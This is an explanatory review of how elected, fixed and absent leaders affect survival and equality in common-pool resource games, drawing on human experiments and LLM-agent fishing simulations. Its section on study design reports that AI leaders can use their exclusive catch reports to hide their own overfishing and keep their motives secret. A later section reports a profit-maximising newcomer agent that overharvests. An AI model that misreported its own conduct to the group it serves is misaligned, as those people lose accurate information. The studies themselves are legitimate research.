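# Elected, fixed and absent leaders in common-pool resource games: effects on group survival and equality

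## The fishing game, the three leadership arrangements and the measures of success

A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery, forest, pasture or groundwater basin, that many people can draw on and that is hard to fence off. Every unit one person takes leaves less for the others. Economists and psychologists use common-pool resource games to study how people manage such stocks. In these games, a few players harvest from one shared stock, usually over many rounds, and may ruin it by taking too much. Since 2024, researchers have also run the games with LLM agents, players whose decisions and speech come from a large language model. Some groups elect a leader, some have one installed by the experimenter, and some have none. Researchers want to know whether this changes how long the stock lasts and how evenly the players share it.

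### Why a shared stock collapses

The best-known account of how a commons collapses is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal to his herd keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and because every other herdsman reasons the same way, the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He saw the same thing happening at sea, where the maritime nations held to the freedom of the seas and fished one species after another towards extinction. Econlib, an online library of economics, traces this reasoning to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so stunted and the grass so bare compared with the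 enclosed fields.

Hardin's remedies were private property, rationed entry, or what he called mutual coercion, which a majority of the people affected would have to agree to. He did not settle who should do the coercing, a role a leader could fill. His pasture is also an extreme case because it has no rules of access. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) object that later writers used the term "common property" for such open-access resources, and so overlooked communities that hold rights in a stock and manage it together.

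Common-pool games are closely related to public goods games, in which players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. To compare the two, Cox and colleagues designed one game of each kind, with the same possible earnings. In the public goods game, four players start with $10 each. Every dollar a player pays in becomes three, which all four split equally, so the payer gets 75 cents back. The common-pool game starts with a fund of $120. Every $3 a player takes out adds only $1 to that player's earnings, so $2 is lost, and each of the four players' shares of the fund falls by 75 cents. In both games, each player ends with $30 if everyone cooperates fully and $10 if nobody cooperates.

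A purely self-interested player would behave the same way in the public goods game and the common-pool game, but it is less clear whether people do. In earlier experiments reviewed by Cox and colleagues, Andreoni found that players cooperated more when they saw their choice as contributing to a public good than when they saw it as a private purchase that left others worse off, while Sell and Son found higher efficiency in the common-pool setting. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, argue that the basic difference between the games is rivalry. One player's enjoyment of a public good doesn't reduce anyone else's, but a fish caught by one player is no longer available to the others. Some of the evidence on leaders comes from public goods games, so it should be applied to the fishing game with caution.

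### The lake

*Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes a typical version of the fishing game for human players. Several people play commercial fishermen for ten seasons and decide each season how much to catch. The experimenter varies one thing between groups, such as whether the players may talk.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a lake of this kind for LLM agents as part of a simulation called GovSim. The lake starts full, with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and all of them fish at once. If they ask for more than the lake contains, the program hands out the fish at random, unit by unit, until none remain. The fishers then learn what each of them caught and discuss the results. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to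 the limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch any more fish. Fishers earn $1,000 for each ton they catch, and the instructions tell them to pursue their own income over many months, without urging either greed or restraint.

GovSim's fishing game has five fishers and runs for 12 months. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) adapted it for an experiment with elections, usually with eight fishers and always with six rounds. They also made regrowth uncertain by multiplying the stock each round by a random factor between 1 and 3.

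How much can each fisher safely take? Let S be the stock before the harvest, M the lake's capacity, ρ the regrowth factor and k the number of fishers, each of whom takes x tons. The harvest leaves S − kx tons, which grow to ρ(S − kx). The lake is exactly full again when

ρ(S − kx) = M,

and solving for x gives the sustainability threshold, the most each player can take while the stock still grows back to full:

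x = (S·ρ − M) / (k·ρ).

For eight fishers and a full lake whose stock doubles, the threshold is (200 − 100)/16, or 6.25 tons each and 50 tons in all. It falls to about 4.17 tons each with a growth factor of 1.5 and rises to about 8.33 with a factor of 3. With a factor of 1, nothing grows back and the threshold is zero. The threshold is also zero whenever the formula gives a negative number, because the lake then cannot refill in one round even if nobody fishes.

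Piatti and colleagues use a slightly looser threshold, the most that the group can take without the stock shrinking. The two thresholds are the same when the lake is full. If the lake holds 80 tons and the remaining fish double, eight fishers can take 5 tons each and keep the stock at 80, but can take only 3.75 tons each if they want the lake full again.

The random factor makes the game harder than its average of 2 suggests. Suppose eight fishers each take 6.25 tons from a full lake of 100 tons, leaving 50. A factor of 1.5 brings the stock back to only 75 tons. A factor of 3 would bring it to 150, but the lake holds only 100, so high draws cannot make up for low ones. On average, the next round starts with 87.5 tons. Kopelman and colleagues report experiments in which uncertainty about the size of a stock, or about its regrowth, led human players to overharvest more.

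Hardin's calculation applies to the lake once the group's catch reaches the threshold. Suppose the fish stock doubles each month and the eight fishers have already caught 50 tons, which is the threshold. Whoever catches one more ton gains the full ton, but next month's stock falls by two tons. If all eight share that loss equally, the catcher loses only a quarter of a ton, while the group loses two tons to gain one. Below the threshold, an extra ton doesn't reduce next month's stock, because the lake would fill up anyway.

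But the lake differs from Hardin's pasture in a way that matters for leadership, because the same fishers meet again next month and even a selfish one has to weigh today's catch against later ones. Restraint can benefit a fisher if the others also hold back. A fisher who expects them to empty the lake has good reason to take as many fish as possible before they do.

### What counts as success

Survival time is the number of rounds a group gets through before its resource collapses. Both AI experiments count the round of the collapse, so a group that empties the lake in the first round scores 1. The count stops when the game ends, so in a six-round game, a group that would have failed in round seven scores 6, the same as a group that would have lasted indefinitely. Survival rate is the share of groups whose resource lasts to the end of the game, which is 12 months for Piatti and colleagues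 and six rounds for Faulkner and colleagues.

Social welfare is the total amount the group harvests over the game. A group that empties a full lake in the first round still scores 100, and a group that survives can score low if it hardly fishes. In Piatti and colleagues' fishing game, groups running on GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024, survived every time, but the average fisher caught about 109 tons with GPT-4-turbo and 71 with GPT-4o. The most each could have caught sustainably was 120 tons.

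The equality index is one minus the Gini coefficient of the players' takings. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of players, with each pair counted twice, divided by twice the number of players times the total catch. An index of 1 means that all players took the same amount. With eight players, the lowest possible index is 0.125, when one player takes everything. The index uses each player's total over the game, so a group whose players take turns at a large catch can still score 1.

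A group can do well on survival and badly on equality, or the reverse, as two invented groups of eight illustrate. Each group fishes for six months in a lake where the fish stock doubles every month. In the uneven group, seven fishers each take 5 tons a month and one takes 13. In the even group, everyone takes 7 tons a month.

| | Uneven group | Even group |
|---|---|---|
| Tons wanted each month | 48 | 56 |
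| Stock at the start of months 1 to 4 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 88, 64, 16 |
| Survival time | 6 | 4 |
| Social welfare | 288 | 184 |
| Equality index | 0.85 | 1 |

The uneven group catches 2 tons a month less than the sustainable total of 50, so the lake refills every month. Its Gini coefficient is 112/768, or about 0.15. The even group exceeds the total by 6 tons a month. Each shortfall leaves fewer fish to breed, and in the fourth month the fishers want 56 tons from a lake that holds 16. If they split those last 16 tons evenly, each has caught 23 tons by then and the group's equality index is exactly 1. The seven modest fishers in the uneven group have caught only 20 tons each at that point, but they pass 23 in the fifth month and end with 30, more than anyone in the even group. Their greedy neighbour ends with 78. Ranking the two groups by fairness therefore gives the opposite order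 from ranking them by how well they preserve the lake.

### Three arrangements and six powers

An elected leader is a group member whom the others choose by vote, usually for a limited term. A fixed leader is chosen by the experimenter or by lottery, and the group cannot replace them. In a leaderless group no member has a formal leading role, but the members may still organise themselves by talking, agreeing on rules and scolding one another. Most leaderless groups in these experiments are therefore unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who do not talk to one another.

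Experiments differ in what they let leaders do, as well as in how leaders get the post. The mildest power is to propose. In Faulkner and colleagues' experiment, leaders write an agenda for the round, but every fisher still chooses a catch in private and may ignore the agenda. These leaders also have the power to inform, because only they see the true catches after the harvest and they write the report that opens the discussion. They can use the report to hide their own overfishing. In GovSim, by contrast, a moderator reads out what everyone caught.

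A stronger leader can make rules that bind the others, such as a cap on catches, and people sometimes welcome this. Kopelman and colleagues describe Tyler and Degoey's survey of 400 people during California's 1991 water shortage. The survey found that people facing a severe shortage willingly gave authorities more control over the water, and judged those authorities' legitimacy largely by whether they allocated it fairly and followed fair procedures.

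Rules need enforcement, so a leader may also have the power to punish or reward, and the effect can depend on who holds that power. In another experiment that Kopelman and colleagues review, Wit and Wilke had 239 managers choose between storing chemical waste, which was cheaper for them, and treating it, which was better for the community. Rewards worked well when they came from the parent company but backfired when they came from the government. Among 124 students, the source of the rewards made no difference.

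Some leaders divide the catch themselves, which gives them direct control over equality and a temptation to take more for themselves. In a different study, Wit and Wilke varied how much a leader kept and how much the followers received. They found that followers backed the leader most when all shares were equal and least when the leader took too much.

The final power on the list is to take last. Cox and colleagues use "boss" for a player who sees what the others have done before choosing but faces the same limit on taking as they do. Their "king" also moves last, but can take as much as remains. Neither needs to give orders to influence the others, who know that someone will act after them. A fisher who leaves fish in the lake for next month may lose them to the king.

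### What the leader wants

How leaders use such powers depends partly on their social value orientation, the psychological term for how much a person, or an AI agent told to play one, weighs others' gains against their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the measure from which the AI experiment takes its categories. As *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider* explains, people choose how to divide resources between themselves and another person, and their choices place them in one of four groups.

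An altruistic person will give up their own gains to help others. A prosocial person wants both sides to do well, or wants the outcome to be fair. An individualistic person pursues their own gain and is largely indifferent to anyone else's, while a competitive person wants to do better than the other and will try to limit the other's gain. These orientations are measured on a scale of angles. At 0 degrees a person values only their own gain, at 45 degrees they value both people's gains equally, and at 90 degrees they value only the other's. Below 0, they want the other to lose for its own sake. Faulkner and colleagues set the boundaries at −12.04 degrees between competitive and individualistic, 22.45 between individualistic and prosocial, and 57.15 between prosocial and altruistic.

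Kopelman and colleagues report that studies consistently find that players with individualist or competitive orientations harvest significantly more from shared stocks than prosocial players do. In one experiment they review, by Roch and Samuelson, uncertainty about the stock widened this gap, as self-interested players took more while prosocial players took the same amount or less.

Orientation is a fairly stable trait that researchers measure in people, but LLM agents get theirs from an instruction. Faulkner and colleagues give each leader an angle, a category and a description of all four types. They also tell leaders to keep their type secret from the voters, who therefore have to judge each candidate by its agenda and record. The ordinary fishers get no orientation.

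## The case for having no leader

A group with no leader avoids the risk that its leader has hidden motives. Advocates of leaderless management also argue that people who share a resource can talk to one another, watch what the others take and set their own rules, and that a group that does this well has little need for a leader. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did the most to develop this case. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) disputed the standard advice that an outside authority must make the rules. That advice rests on the assumptions that users think only of immediate gain, that officials can work out good rules fairly easily, and that nobody can organise without central direction.

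### Rules made by the users

Much of Ostrom's evidence came from the field. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, and the rules that local users had worked out lost their legal standing. Governments lacked the money and staff to monitor these resources, so in practice anyone could use them. Ostrom cites studies of the damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa. She also cites Lam's study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, which found that crude systems of mud, rock and sticks run by farmers produced better harvests than concrete and iron systems run by national agencies.

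In her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She had hoped to find particular rules that worked, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she looked for broader regularities. She arrived at eight, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
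- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

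Ostrom's list includes monitors and governments but no leader. However, she was mainly comparing users with outside officials, and a village that runs its own canal may well have a headman or a committee chair. Her field evidence therefore supports self-rule more strongly than it supports having no leader.

Ostrom also had a theoretical reason to distrust central direction. Nobody can know in advance whether a new rule will help, so she treated every rule as an experiment that might fail. Many local groups trying different sets of rules at once are more likely to find a good one than a central designer who tries one set on everybody. But she thought the groups still needed larger bodies to resolve conflicts between them, supply scientific knowledge and look after resources too big for any one group.

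### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Villages differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from field cases what makes self-rule work. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments on the question. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's claim in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. In the experiments, a covenant is an agreement that no outsider enforces, and the sword is the players' power to fine one another.

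In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 points per token, and a common pool. If the group put E tokens into the pool, it paid out 23E − 0.25E² points, which the players shared in proportion to their tokens. Compared with leaving everything in the safe market, the group gained

18E − 0.25E².

This gain peaks at 324 points when the group's total, E, is 36 tokens, and falls to zero at 72. A player who puts in x tokens gains x(18 − 0.25E), and a selfish player keeps adding tokens until 18 − 0.25E − 0.25x = 0. If all eight players do this, E = 8x, so x = 8. Together they would therefore put in 64 tokens and gain 128 points, about 40% of the maximum. The pool resets every round and cannot collapse, so the experiments measure lost earnings, not survival time.

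Some groups had 10 tokens per player and others had 25. Ostrom's review gives the results as a share of the maximum gain:

| What the players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | close to 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another without talking | – | 39% before the costs of fining |
| Talk once, then fine | – | 85%, or 69% after the costs |
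| Agree on their own target and fines | – | 93% in the groups that did so |

When players could not talk to each other, the groups with 25 tokens per player did slightly worse than they would have by putting nothing into the pool. Players put in more and more tokens until the yield dropped, cut back until it recovered, and then increased their contributions again.

When players could sit together and talk before each round, they agreed on how many tokens to invest and mostly kept to it in private, although standard game theory predicts that talk will change nothing because nobody has to keep a promise. Players with 10 tokens each broke the agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions (5%), compared with 13% for players with 25 tokens. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Scolding the unknown culprit with a remark such as "Some scumbucket is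 investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to keep players to the agreement.

Fines alone were a poor substitute for talk because their cost wiped out the gains. Players readily paid to fine those who had put in too much, but some also fined players who had put in little, apparently in revenge for earlier fines. Groups did best when experienced players could choose their own target and penalties together. Four of six groups reached an agreement and broke it only 4% of the time. The two groups that did not agree earned 56% of the maximum. The agreement can't be credited with the whole difference, since there were only six groups and players who manage to agree on a rule may be more cooperative to begin with.

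Later work has made punishment look less important. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that agreements between players raised cooperation, but letting players punish one another didn't, with or without agreements. Groups may also not need anyone to order them to disclose their catches. Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, compared two voluntary ways of sharing information with a mandatory one, and found that average extraction could be lower under a voluntary scheme.

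Talk has limits, one of which is that fewer cheats can ruin an agreement when each member is able to take more from the pool. Suppose a group has agreed to put in 36 tokens, the best total, or an average of 4.5 each. If two players with 10 tokens each put in everything they have, the total rises to 47 and the group still gets 91% of the maximum gain. If two players with 25 tokens each do so, the total rises to 77 and the group as a whole earns less than if it had left the pool alone.

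Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, compared these results with those of a similar game in which 12 players talked in a computer chat room. The chatting groups earned 65% of the maximum gain in the first five rounds but 39% in the last five, not far above the 27% earned by groups that could not talk. The decline might be due to the larger number of players, the lack of face-to-face contact or the finer choices that the game offered, but Buckley and colleagues could not tell which.

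### Self-rule in a divided fishery

The token experiments compare groups with more and fewer means of governing themselves. *TURF Wars* (Brozyna and Walsh, 2019) studied territorial use rights in fisheries (TURFs), which give a community or a group of fishers control over its own stretch of water. University students fished either as one group of six or as two groups of three that could poach in each other's half. In some fisheries an outside authority set the rules, while in others the fishers democratically chose their own catch limit and level of surveillance.

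Self-managing fishers earned 23% more and took 12% fewer fish. They also put more effort into enforcing the rules and obeyed them more often. In divided fisheries, poaching cut incomes by 37% and fishers took 20% more fish. A group that governs itself well can still poach from its neighbours, and two such groups may have nobody to settle disputes between them. Ostrom's principles address this danger by calling for clear boundaries and for larger bodies above the local ones. In an earlier experiment by Chávez and colleagues, which Brozyna and Walsh review, fishers struggled to keep poachers out by themselves, but government surveillance deterred poachers.

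Other experiments in the same review give less support to self-rule. When Velez and colleagues let resource users vote on enforcement, 80% of them chose weak surveillance and low penalties, although stronger enforcement would have earned them more. Janssen and colleagues found that users broke rules they had chosen themselves. Abatayo and Lynham found that communication improved results, but that efficiency did not depend on whether the users or the experimenter had chosen the rules. If they are right, much of the apparent benefit of self-rule comes from communication, which is also possible in a group with a leader.

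The authority in Brozyna and Walsh's study was also an outsider. Their result counts against rule by outsiders, but it does not show how the students would have done under a leader from their own group.

### Leaderless AI agents

Piatti and colleagues gave LLM agents much the same freedom in 2024. The agents in their simulation, GovSim, can talk, but they have no leader and cannot fine each other. GovSim has three games with the same mathematics, set around the lake, a pasture that shepherds share, and a river that factory owners pollute. Each model played each game five times, so every survival rate below is based on 15 runs.

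| Model | Survival rate | Average survival time, out of 12 months | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 9.3 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 46.7% | 6.9 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 40.0% | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-110B (Alibaba) | 20.0% | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6.7% | 3.9 | 0.91 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

Equality predicted survival poorly. Groups running on Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 0.91 for equality even though they destroyed their resource in the first month of every run.

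GPT-4o's groups survived every fishing run, so they must have survived only three of the ten pasture and river runs. GPT-4-turbo's groups survived one of those ten. The incentives were the same in all three games, so greed is an unlikely explanation for the failures. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing game is easier because an agent has to think only about fish, whereas a shepherd must work out how sheep affect grass.

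Adding one sentence to each agent's memory lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence gave the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. The agents could use this information without a leader, although a leader could also have supplied it.

Conversation also mattered. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, more than half of their remarks were negotiation, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Only about 1% of their remarks were excuses or punishment, whereas Ostrom's players were quick to scold.

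A group like this has little protection against a member who ignores its norms. In another test, four GPT-4o agents played together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the equality index from 0.94 to 0.72. The agents had only persuasion to restrain the newcomer. In one of the better runs, it took a large harvest at first, then cut back after the others explained the limit.

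The low survival rates of 2024 are not evidence that AI agents need a leader today, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and current ones reason far better. In Piatti and colleagues' tests, models that were better at working out the sustainable limit also survived longer, so leaderless groups of newer models could well do much better in the same games. However, skill at arithmetic would not by itself stop a greedy newcomer.

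### Who does the work of making rules?

The main objection to leaderless management is that making rules is a job each member would rather leave to others. Suppose that a good set of rules would earn each of eight fishers an extra $10, but that writing the rules and persuading everyone to accept them would cost one fisher $15 in time and effort. The rules would earn the group $80, but whoever did the work would lose $5, so a selfish fisher would not do it. Even if the work cost only $5, each fisher would prefer that somebody else did it. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, because solving the original problem creates another of the same kind. Ostrom acknowledges that this dilemma is the basis for the usual advice to let an outside authority make and enforce the rules.

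Her own reply is that four of the six laboratory groups did the work anyway. But the experimenters had called the meeting, set aside the time and told the players what they could decide. Fishers on a real lake would need one of their own to start arranging all of that.

In *Voluntary leadership and the emergence of institutions for self-governance*, Andersson, Chang and Molina-Garzón (2020) observe that Ostrom's eight principles leave out leadership. To study who initiates self-governance, they ran an experiment with 128 forest users from eight villages in Bolivia and Uganda, who played in 16 groups of eight for about a day's wages or somewhat more. Each group shared an imaginary forest of up to 100 trees, in which two new trees grew for every ten left standing. In each of 15 rounds, the players decided privately how many trees to cut, and they could talk face to face throughout. Each player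 would end with 22 tokens if everyone always cut as much as the game allowed, and with 66.5 under the best joint strategy.

In groups with no appointed leader, observers noted who took the initiative and proposed a course of action, and how far the group agreed on making common rules. Andersson and colleagues counted such a volunteer as unselfish if, in the round before, he or she had cut no more than was best for the group. Agreement on rules was about 14 percentage points higher in rounds with an unselfish volunteer than in the same group's other rounds. Volunteers who had cut too much made no significant difference. Age, sex, education and wealth didn't explain the effect.

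Unselfish volunteers mattered most when the forest was shrinking slowly and hardly anyone was talking. In the extreme case, where at most one person spoke and the forest shrank little or not at all, agreement was 53 points higher with an unselfish volunteer than without one. The effect disappeared when many people talked or the forest was shrinking fast. Groups that discussed the problem openly or faced an obvious crisis could apparently agree on a rule without any one person's example.

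This partly answers the objection. Some people will take on the work of making rules, and others will follow their lead, at least when the volunteers don't seem self-interested. But Andersson and colleagues did not assign volunteers to groups at random. Comparing rounds within the same group removes lasting differences between villages, but something that changed between rounds, such as a rise in goodwill, could have produced both the volunteer and the agreement. Players also could not see what a volunteer had cut, so they had to guess from talk, manner and what they knew of the person. The 14 points measure only agreement on rules. A group can agree on a rule and then break it, as Janssen and colleagues found, so the figure doesn't show how much longer the forest would last.

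### Is a group with volunteers still leaderless?

The forest groups were leaderless in the sense that no member held a formal leading role. Andersson and colleagues make a similar distinction. Elected and appointed leaders owe their position to existing rules and can call on the authority that comes with it, whereas anyone in the group can become a volunteer leader by speaking up, without such rules or authority. Different players did so at different times, which is why Andersson and colleagues treat leadership as something people do rather than as a kind of person.

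Researchers who study public goods games often define a leader differently. *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* defines a leader as the player who contributes first, in view of the others, and a leaderless group as one whose members all contribute at the same time. The villagers cut their trees simultaneously and in private, so their groups would also count as leaderless under that definition, no matter how much one villager did to bring the others together.

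A volunteer has less power than a formal leader. A volunteer can propose a rule but cannot impose it, and has no special right to fine people, divide the catch or decide what the others get to know. If the group dislikes the proposal, it can ignore it and listen to somebody else. Ostrom's case against putting someone in charge is compatible with such volunteers, and probably depends on them. But a group without a leader cannot ensure that an unselfish volunteer comes forward, and few people speak at all in the groups where one would help most.

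## The case for one fixed leader

A group could put one person in charge from the start and keep them there, rather than wait for an unselfish volunteer who may come too late. Supporters of this arrangement expect a single leader to make decisions faster than a group meeting would allow, coordinate everyone's harvest and keep the rules steady from season to season. Above all, they expect the leader to limit the harvests of people who would otherwise take too much.

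### From the pasture to Leviathan

The argument for imposed restraint starts with Hardin, who did not trust appeals to people's sense of responsibility. He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and nobody expects lectures to stop robbers. Hardin wanted rules to protect shared resources too, though they could be milder than a ban. Parking meters and traffic fines limit how long drivers keep a space by making long stays expensive. Taxes have to be compulsory because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience. A voluntary catch limit has the same weakness, since the fishers who respect it leave more fish for those who don't. Hardin admitted that his remedies could be unfair, but thought that "injustice is preferable to total ruin".

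In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) models a shared pasture as a game between two herders. If both limit their animals, each earns 10 units of profit, and if neither does, each earns nothing. If only one limits his animals, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns 1 unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so two selfish herders both overgraze and earn nothing.

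Now suppose a ruler imposes a fine of 2 units on anyone who overgrazes. Overgrazing next to a restrained neighbour now earns 9, less than the 10 from holding back. Overgrazing next to a greedy neighbour earns −2, less than the −1 from holding back. Both herders therefore do best to hold back, so the ruler never collects a fine.

This works only if the ruler knows who overgrazed. Suppose the ruler judges each herder correctly with probability p, and otherwise fines a restrained herder or lets a greedy one off. A greedy herder then expects to pay 2p and a restrained one 2(1 − p), so overgrazing raises a herder's expected fine by 4p − 2. This increase exceeds the 1 unit gained from overgrazing only if p is above 0.75. If the ruler is right 70% of the time, the herders still overgraze, and they pay fines as well.

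Some writers concluded from Hardin's argument that only a powerful central authority could save a commons. *Reflections on the Commons* quotes Ophuls, who wrote in 1973 that people could avoid the tragedy only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. In 1988, *The Economist* asserted that fishermen left to themselves would overexploit their stocks, and that managers needed "effective hegemony over them".

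Hardin's 1968 essay doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since he wanted coercion only if the majority agreed to it. Coercion also doesn't require a single ruler, because the herders' fine would work just as well if a committee with changing members collected it. The need for coercion is a reason to have rules and penalties, but the case for one lasting leader needs another argument.

### Speed, planning and a long view

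Speed is one such advantage. In the lake with eight fishers and a stock that normally doubles, a bad month that leaves only 75 tons cuts the sustainability threshold from 6.25 tons each to about 3.1, so the fishers have to halve their catch at the next harvest. A leader with the power to set limits can announce the new one at once, while fishers who decide in a meeting may still be arguing over who should cut back most when the harvest begins.

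Groups can be very slow to write their own rules. Ostrom describes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers competed, sometimes violently, for the best spots in the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative devised a rota. The fishers draw lots for named sites each September and then move one site a day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. The system has worked well, but it took more than a decade of trial and error. A group whose lake can collapse within a few months does not have that much time.

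Ostrom uses the Alanya fishery to argue against central control. She points out that government officials could hardly have mapped the fishing sites without fishing there for a long time. Her objection is weaker against a leader from within the group, who can know the fishery as well as anyone. But a leader can also impose a bad plan quickly, and a fixed leader may keep it in place for years.

A permanent leader might also take a longer view, because someone who expects to be in charge next year has a reason to conserve the resource. An experiment by Mannix, reviewed by Kopelman and colleagues, gives this idea some indirect support. Groups distributed a resource that lost value over time, at a rate of either 12% or 2%. With the faster loss, players more often formed small coalitions that excluded others, and both individuals and groups earned less. Groups facing the slower loss made their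 pool grow. Future resources were worth more to these groups, as they might be to a permanent leader, but Mannix did not vary how long anyone led.

### When people ask for a leader

People are more willing to accept a leader when they see a resource being overused. Van Vugt and De Cremer (2002), in *Leader Endorsement in Social Dilemmas*, cite a 1983 experiment by Messick and colleagues as evidence that people value leaders for their usefulness. In it, 80 undergraduates in groups of six harvested from a pool that regrew, with the task of taking as much as they could while maintaining it. The experimenters gave them false reports about the others' harvests, so that a third of the students believed the others were overusing the pool, a third that they were underusing it, and a third that they were using it about as well as possible.

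The students then voted on whether to replace free access to the pool with a leader. Those who had seen reports of overuse were more likely to vote for a leader. The experimenters had invented the reports, so the result cannot be due to greedy groups being keener on leaders.

Some students responded to overuse by restraining themselves. Those who expected others to do the same took less than those with little trust. Van Vugt and De Cremer describe a related public goods experiment by Yamagishi, in which penalties for free riders raised average contributions and had more effect on people with little trust in others. These results fit the argument for coercion fairly well, because those people were the least likely to cooperate without penalties.

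Follow-up studies by Samuelson, Messick, Wilke, Wit and others helped establish when groups want leaders. According to Kopelman and colleagues, groups choose a leader when they have managed the resource badly and some members have ended up with more than others. Followers then support the leader if the resource is maintained.

But people can want a leader without wanting one who can't be removed. Messick and colleagues offered participants an elected leader. Van Vugt and De Cremer report that people are reluctant to vote for an autocrat even in a collective crisis. When Rutte and Wilke offered participants several ways of making decisions in 1985, the participants tended to prefer majority or unanimity rules. Van Vugt and De Cremer suggest that people may fear losing control or being exploited.

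These preferences are a practical problem for a fixed leader, who may need the group's goodwill to be effective. But they don't show that the leader would manage the resource badly, since people may dislike an arrangement that leaves them better off.

### Ten leaders who could take everything

In *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams*, Van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton (2008) tested whether people are right to fear exploitation. Economists associate this problem with the owner of a small firm. An owner who keeps the profits has good reason to make sure the staff work hard, but also to pay them as little as possible.

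In the experiment, 80 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played 15 rounds in 20 teams of four, without talking. In every round, each member chose whether to work or shirk, and a shirker kept 120 points. If n members worked, the team produced 60n² points, so one worker produced 60 points and four produced 960.

Ten teams had no leader and always split the output equally. If three members of such a team worked, the fourth could earn 240 points by working too, or 255 by shirking, so a selfish member would shirk. In the other ten teams, the computer picked one member at random to lead for all 15 rounds. The leader also chose whether to work, then saw who had worked and divided the output however he or she liked. Standard game theory predicts that such a leader won't help, because a selfish leader would keep everything, the others would expect this, and nobody would work.

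In fact, the teams with leaders produced more than twice as much:

| Average per round | No leader | Random leader |
|---|---|---|
| Members who worked | 1.75 | 3.03 |
| Team output | 314 | 682 |
| Team earnings, including what shirkers kept | 584 | 798 |
| Share of the maximum earnings | 61% | 83% |

All four members worked in 63% of the rounds with a leader, compared with 19% of those without. Leaders earned the most, at 239 points a round, but their followers also earned more than people in leaderless teams, averaging 186 points compared with 146. The evidence for the followers' gain is weaker than for the rise in output, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

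For most of the game, seven of the ten leaders split the output equally among the members who had worked and gave shirkers nothing. Teams generally did much better when their leader used this rule from the first round. Seven leaders began with it, and five of their teams earned the maximum from the second round until at least the thirteenth. Of the three teams whose leaders began differently, two soon earned no more than they would have if everyone had shirked. The third recovered after its leader adopted the rule in round 3.

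Most of the leaders were less fair than they first appeared. Six of the ten eventually took the entire output for themselves, one in round 11, one in round 13 and four in round 14. Only two rewarded work to the end, and the other two led the teams that did badly throughout. Once a leader had taken everything, the team almost stopped working. Members of those six teams chose to work in only three of their 40 remaining decisions.

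### Why selfish leaders may behave well

Van der Heijden and colleagues explain the timing with a model of reputation. Suppose that some leaders are fair and others are opportunists, and that followers can't tell which kind they have. An opportunist who takes everything is exposed, and nobody works for that leader again, so opportunists do best to act fairly until near the end. Followers know this, so they can safely work in the early rounds even if they suspect that their leader is selfish.

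In a game with only one round, a follower earns 120 points for certain by shirking. If everyone works, a follower earns 240 under a fair leader and nothing under an opportunist, so it is worth working only if the chance of a fair leader is at least one half. With two rounds, a chance of one quarter is enough for everyone to work in the first. Each extra round halves the required chance, and with 15 rounds it is about 1 in 33,000. If one leader in five is truly fair, as in the experiment, the model predicts that everyone will work up to round 13. In the actual teams, 82% of members worked in rounds 1 to 13, then 60% in round 14 and 13% in round 15.

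The model supports giving a leader a long time in office, because an opportunist behaves honestly when they expect future rounds. It also implies that a leader whose last day is known becomes dangerous shortly before it.

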